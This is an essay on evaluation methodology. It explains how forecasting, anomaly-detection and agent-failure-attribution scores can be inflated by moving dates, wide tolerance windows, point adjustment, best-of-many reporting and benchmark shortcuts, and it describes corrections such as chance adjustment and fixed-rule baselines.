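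### Always two years away

Another trick is to announce every January that a milestone is two years away. If it arrives exactly ten years after the first announcement, the forecast made two years before it arrived was exactly right, and the last one was only a year off. A rival who predicted twelve years at the start and kept to that date was always two years off. A grader who looks only at the final forecasts will prefer the first forecaster, and so will a reader who remembers only the forecast that was exactly right.

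The defence is to score every dated version of a forecast. The ten annual forecasts were wrong by an average of 3.7 years, compared with 2 years for the rival. Each version should be weighted by how long it stood, so that nobody gains weight by publishing more often.

This requires an archive that forecasters can't edit. The ten versions still count as only one test, because they all depend on the same arrival date. A moving date also doesn't prove bad faith. If a milestone has a 29% chance of arriving in any year that it hasn't yet arrived, the median wait is always two years, and a forecaster can honestly keep saying "two years away". But someone who believed that would have given only a 3% chance to a wait of more than ten years. Over many milestones, about half should arrive within two years of each forecast.

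### Flexible windows and vague claims

Far put the milestone four quarters too early, but a grader who sees this can still call it a hit by deciding that a year's tolerance is reasonable. Fixing the window before the forecasts come in prevents this, though a window chosen that early may suit some questions badly. Three months is generous for a product due next quarter and strict for a milestone expected in 2040. The grader can instead announce a rule in advance, such as a tolerance of 20% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, or commit to reporting scores for several window widths.

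Vague wording has the same effect without a window. "AI will begin to change how scientists work" is close to almost any outcome. To test a claim like this, the grader can write ten possible outcomes, from stagnation to a great breakthrough, and have someone who doesn't know what actually happened mark the claim against each. If it passes on eight, a hit means little. This test takes work, and the result depends on which outcomes the grader invents. A strict rule against vague claims would also throw out forecasts that were useful about a trend but vague about its size, which is one reason graders give half credit.

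### When random alarms beat published methods

The clearest warning about tolerance comes from anomaly detection, in which programs monitor sensor readings and flag the moments when something is wrong. For years, researchers scored these programs with point adjustment, which gave a program credit for every moment of a fault if it flagged any one of them. This was sensible, since one alarm is enough to make an engineer look.

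But random alarms can easily hit a long fault. If a program flags 1% of 10,000 readings at random, and one fault covers 500 of them, it will flag on average 5 faulty readings and 95 normal ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faulty readings caught, is about 0.02. The chance that at least one alarm hits the fault is over 99%, and point adjustment then counts all 500 faulty readings as caught, which raises the F1 score to 0.91.

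*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) compared random scores with seven published methods on five datasets. The table gives F1 scores, including the best published method's score in each column.

| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best method, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best method, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
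| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random scores won on four of the five datasets. The exception was the server data, where the average fault lasts only 90 readings, so random alarms miss more faults. The unadjusted scores show that some methods had real skill, which point adjustment had hidden.

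Researchers have since proposed stricter measures. Kim and colleagues' own version gives credit for the whole fault only if the program flags more than K% of it. Another, described in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), requires an alarm within the first k readings of the fault. Range-based recall splits the credit for each fault in two, as *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) sets out. Leaving aside extra weight for early detection, the credit is

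α × (1 if any alarm touches the fault, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of the fault covered) / (number of separate alarms touching it).

With α = 1, a detector again gets full credit for an event by flagging any part of it. *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) shows a poor detector scoring close to 1 under similar settings. Affiliation measures instead pair predicted events with real ones and score how close they are in time.

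*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested replacements for point adjustment on 250 recordings, counting how often a detector with no skill reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With one random attempt, this happened on 11% of recordings for affiliation F1 and 1% for range-based F1. Taking the best of 41 random attempts raised these figures to 98% and 6%. The corresponding figure for point adjustment was about 76%, so affiliation F1 was easier to exploit than the measure it was meant to improve on.

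Reporting the best of many attempts is another way of choosing after seeing the results, and milder forms are common. According to *DQE* (2026), researchers usually pick the alarm threshold that gives each model its best score on each recording. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) also reports threshold-dependent measures at their best threshold, though it does this for every method.

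Lyu also moved correct detections away from the real faults. Affiliation F1 still gave them at least 98% of the best detector's score after a shift of four times the typical fault's length. Range-based F1 and measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are right, tolerated a shift of only half that length, but they were also among the hardest for random detectors to exploit. The safest measures therefore bring back much of the double penalty, which is a problem for anyone who wants to forgive displacement.

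One way to keep a wide tolerance is to subtract what luck would earn. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a standard correction:

adjusted score = (V − C) / (M − C),

where V is the score, C is the expected score of a random detector and M is the highest possible score. For a milestone in quarter 5 of eight, a random quarter is within one quarter of the right answer 38% of the time and within three quarters 88% of the time. Suppose a forecaster dates many such milestones and gets 60% within one quarter and 90% within three. The adjusted scores are 0.36 and 0.20. The wider window raised the hit rate but left less evidence of skill.

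A grader with a list of AI milestones can run the same checks by shuffling the predicted dates among the milestones, then shifting every date by a year. If the altered forecasts score nearly as well as the real ones, the tolerance is too wide. The results will be noisy for a short list, and forecasts that beat shuffled dates may still score worse than a simple fixed rule.

### Where did the AI agent go wrong?

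In one current AI evaluation, a judge reads the log of a long task that an AI agent or team of agents failed, and names the step that caused the failure. This task has the same form as a date forecast with a tolerance. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 such logs. The right answer is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Some tolerance seems fair, because the three human experts who labelled the logs were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

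Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o in several ways. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole log before answering, and in the step-by-step method, it stopped at the first step that looked wrong. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) later tested a system that traces how each step depends on earlier ones. The table gives accuracy on the 58 longer logs, which have up to 130 steps.

| Tolerance | Random guess, at most | All-at-once | Step-by-step | FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 | FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 |
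|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.2% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| ±1 step | 12.5% | 12.1% | 14.7% | 32.5% | 32.8% |
| ±2 | 20.8% | 19.8% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 34.5% |
| ±3 | 29.1% | 30.2% | 18.1% | 40.0% | 37.9% |
| ±4 | 37.4% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 45.6% | 51.7% |
| ±5 | 45.8% | 43.1% | 33.6% | 49.1% | 53.4% |

The second column comes from Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16% for an exact random guess. A tolerance of k steps covers at most 2k + 1 steps, so a random guess scores at most 2k + 1 times as much. The real score is lower because the window extends past the ends of short logs.

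The all-at-once method's accuracy rises almost tenfold across the table, but it stays close to the most that guessing could achieve. The choice of tolerance also decides which GPT-4o method looks better. Step-by-step scores higher when answers must be exact or within one step, but all-at-once scores higher from two steps onwards. A researcher who chose the tolerance after seeing the results could make either method look better. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) avoids this by using one tolerance in all its experiments, and *StepFinder* (2026) reports every tolerance from one to five steps.

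FALAT is clearly better than guessing for exact answers, where the DeepSeek version leads by 25 percentage points. Within a five-step window, its lead over the ceiling is 3 points, less than the standard error of about 7 points for 58 logs. Accuracy can never fall as the window widens, and luck alone could account for the rise seen here. The exact score is therefore better evidence of skill than the rise, which Rafi and colleagues take as a sign that the system usually gets close even when it isn't exactly right.

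Zhang and colleagues left the shorter logs out of the tolerance test because those logs have at most ten steps. With a tolerance of five steps, a judge that always named step 5 would be marked correct on all of them.

Random guessing is also too weak a baseline. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, report that naming the longest step is right 19.5% of the time on a test sample of the longer logs, more than twice the exact accuracy of either GPT-4o method. Their own method reaches 34.5%.

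In a different set of logs, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and in such cases the label by convention marks the point where they stopped. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best fixed rule (always naming the first, middle or last step) from a method's accuracy. They choose the rule on a random half of the logs and score it on the other half, so that the baseline doesn't gain from being picked after its score is known.

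Exact scoring can also reward a shortcut, as Xu and Gao showed with another benchmark. Its makers had inserted errors into the logs, and in one group the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error, so naming the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the labels for these logs scored at least as well, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error and left the error in place. Models without that training lost at most 9.

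### What each method rewards

The table shows whether a forecaster can expect to gain from each behaviour, assuming the grader fixes any window in advance and scores every version of a forecast. A dash means the behaviour doesn't apply to the kind of forecast being scored. The FSS rewards false certainty only slightly. With a one-quarter window, a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% for one quarter and 40% for the next can raise the expected score from 0.684 to 0.686 by claiming 65% and 35%.

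| Method | Blurring amounts | False certainty | Over-prediction | Several dates for one event | Staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in each quarter | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if forecasters must name one quarter and none is above 50% |
| FSS | Usually | Slightly | Yes, unless the pattern is perfect | Yes | No |
| Squared error of window fractions | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if forecasters must name one date and are unsure |
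| Hits within a tolerance, ignoring false alarms | – | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Point adjustment | – | – | Yes, if events are long | Yes, if events are long | No |
| One-to-one matching with a price u | – | – | No | No | Yes, if the expected error is above u |
| Transport distance alone | No | Yes | No penalty if totals are rescaled | No | No score |
| RPS, CRPS or log score for a date | – | No | No | No | No |
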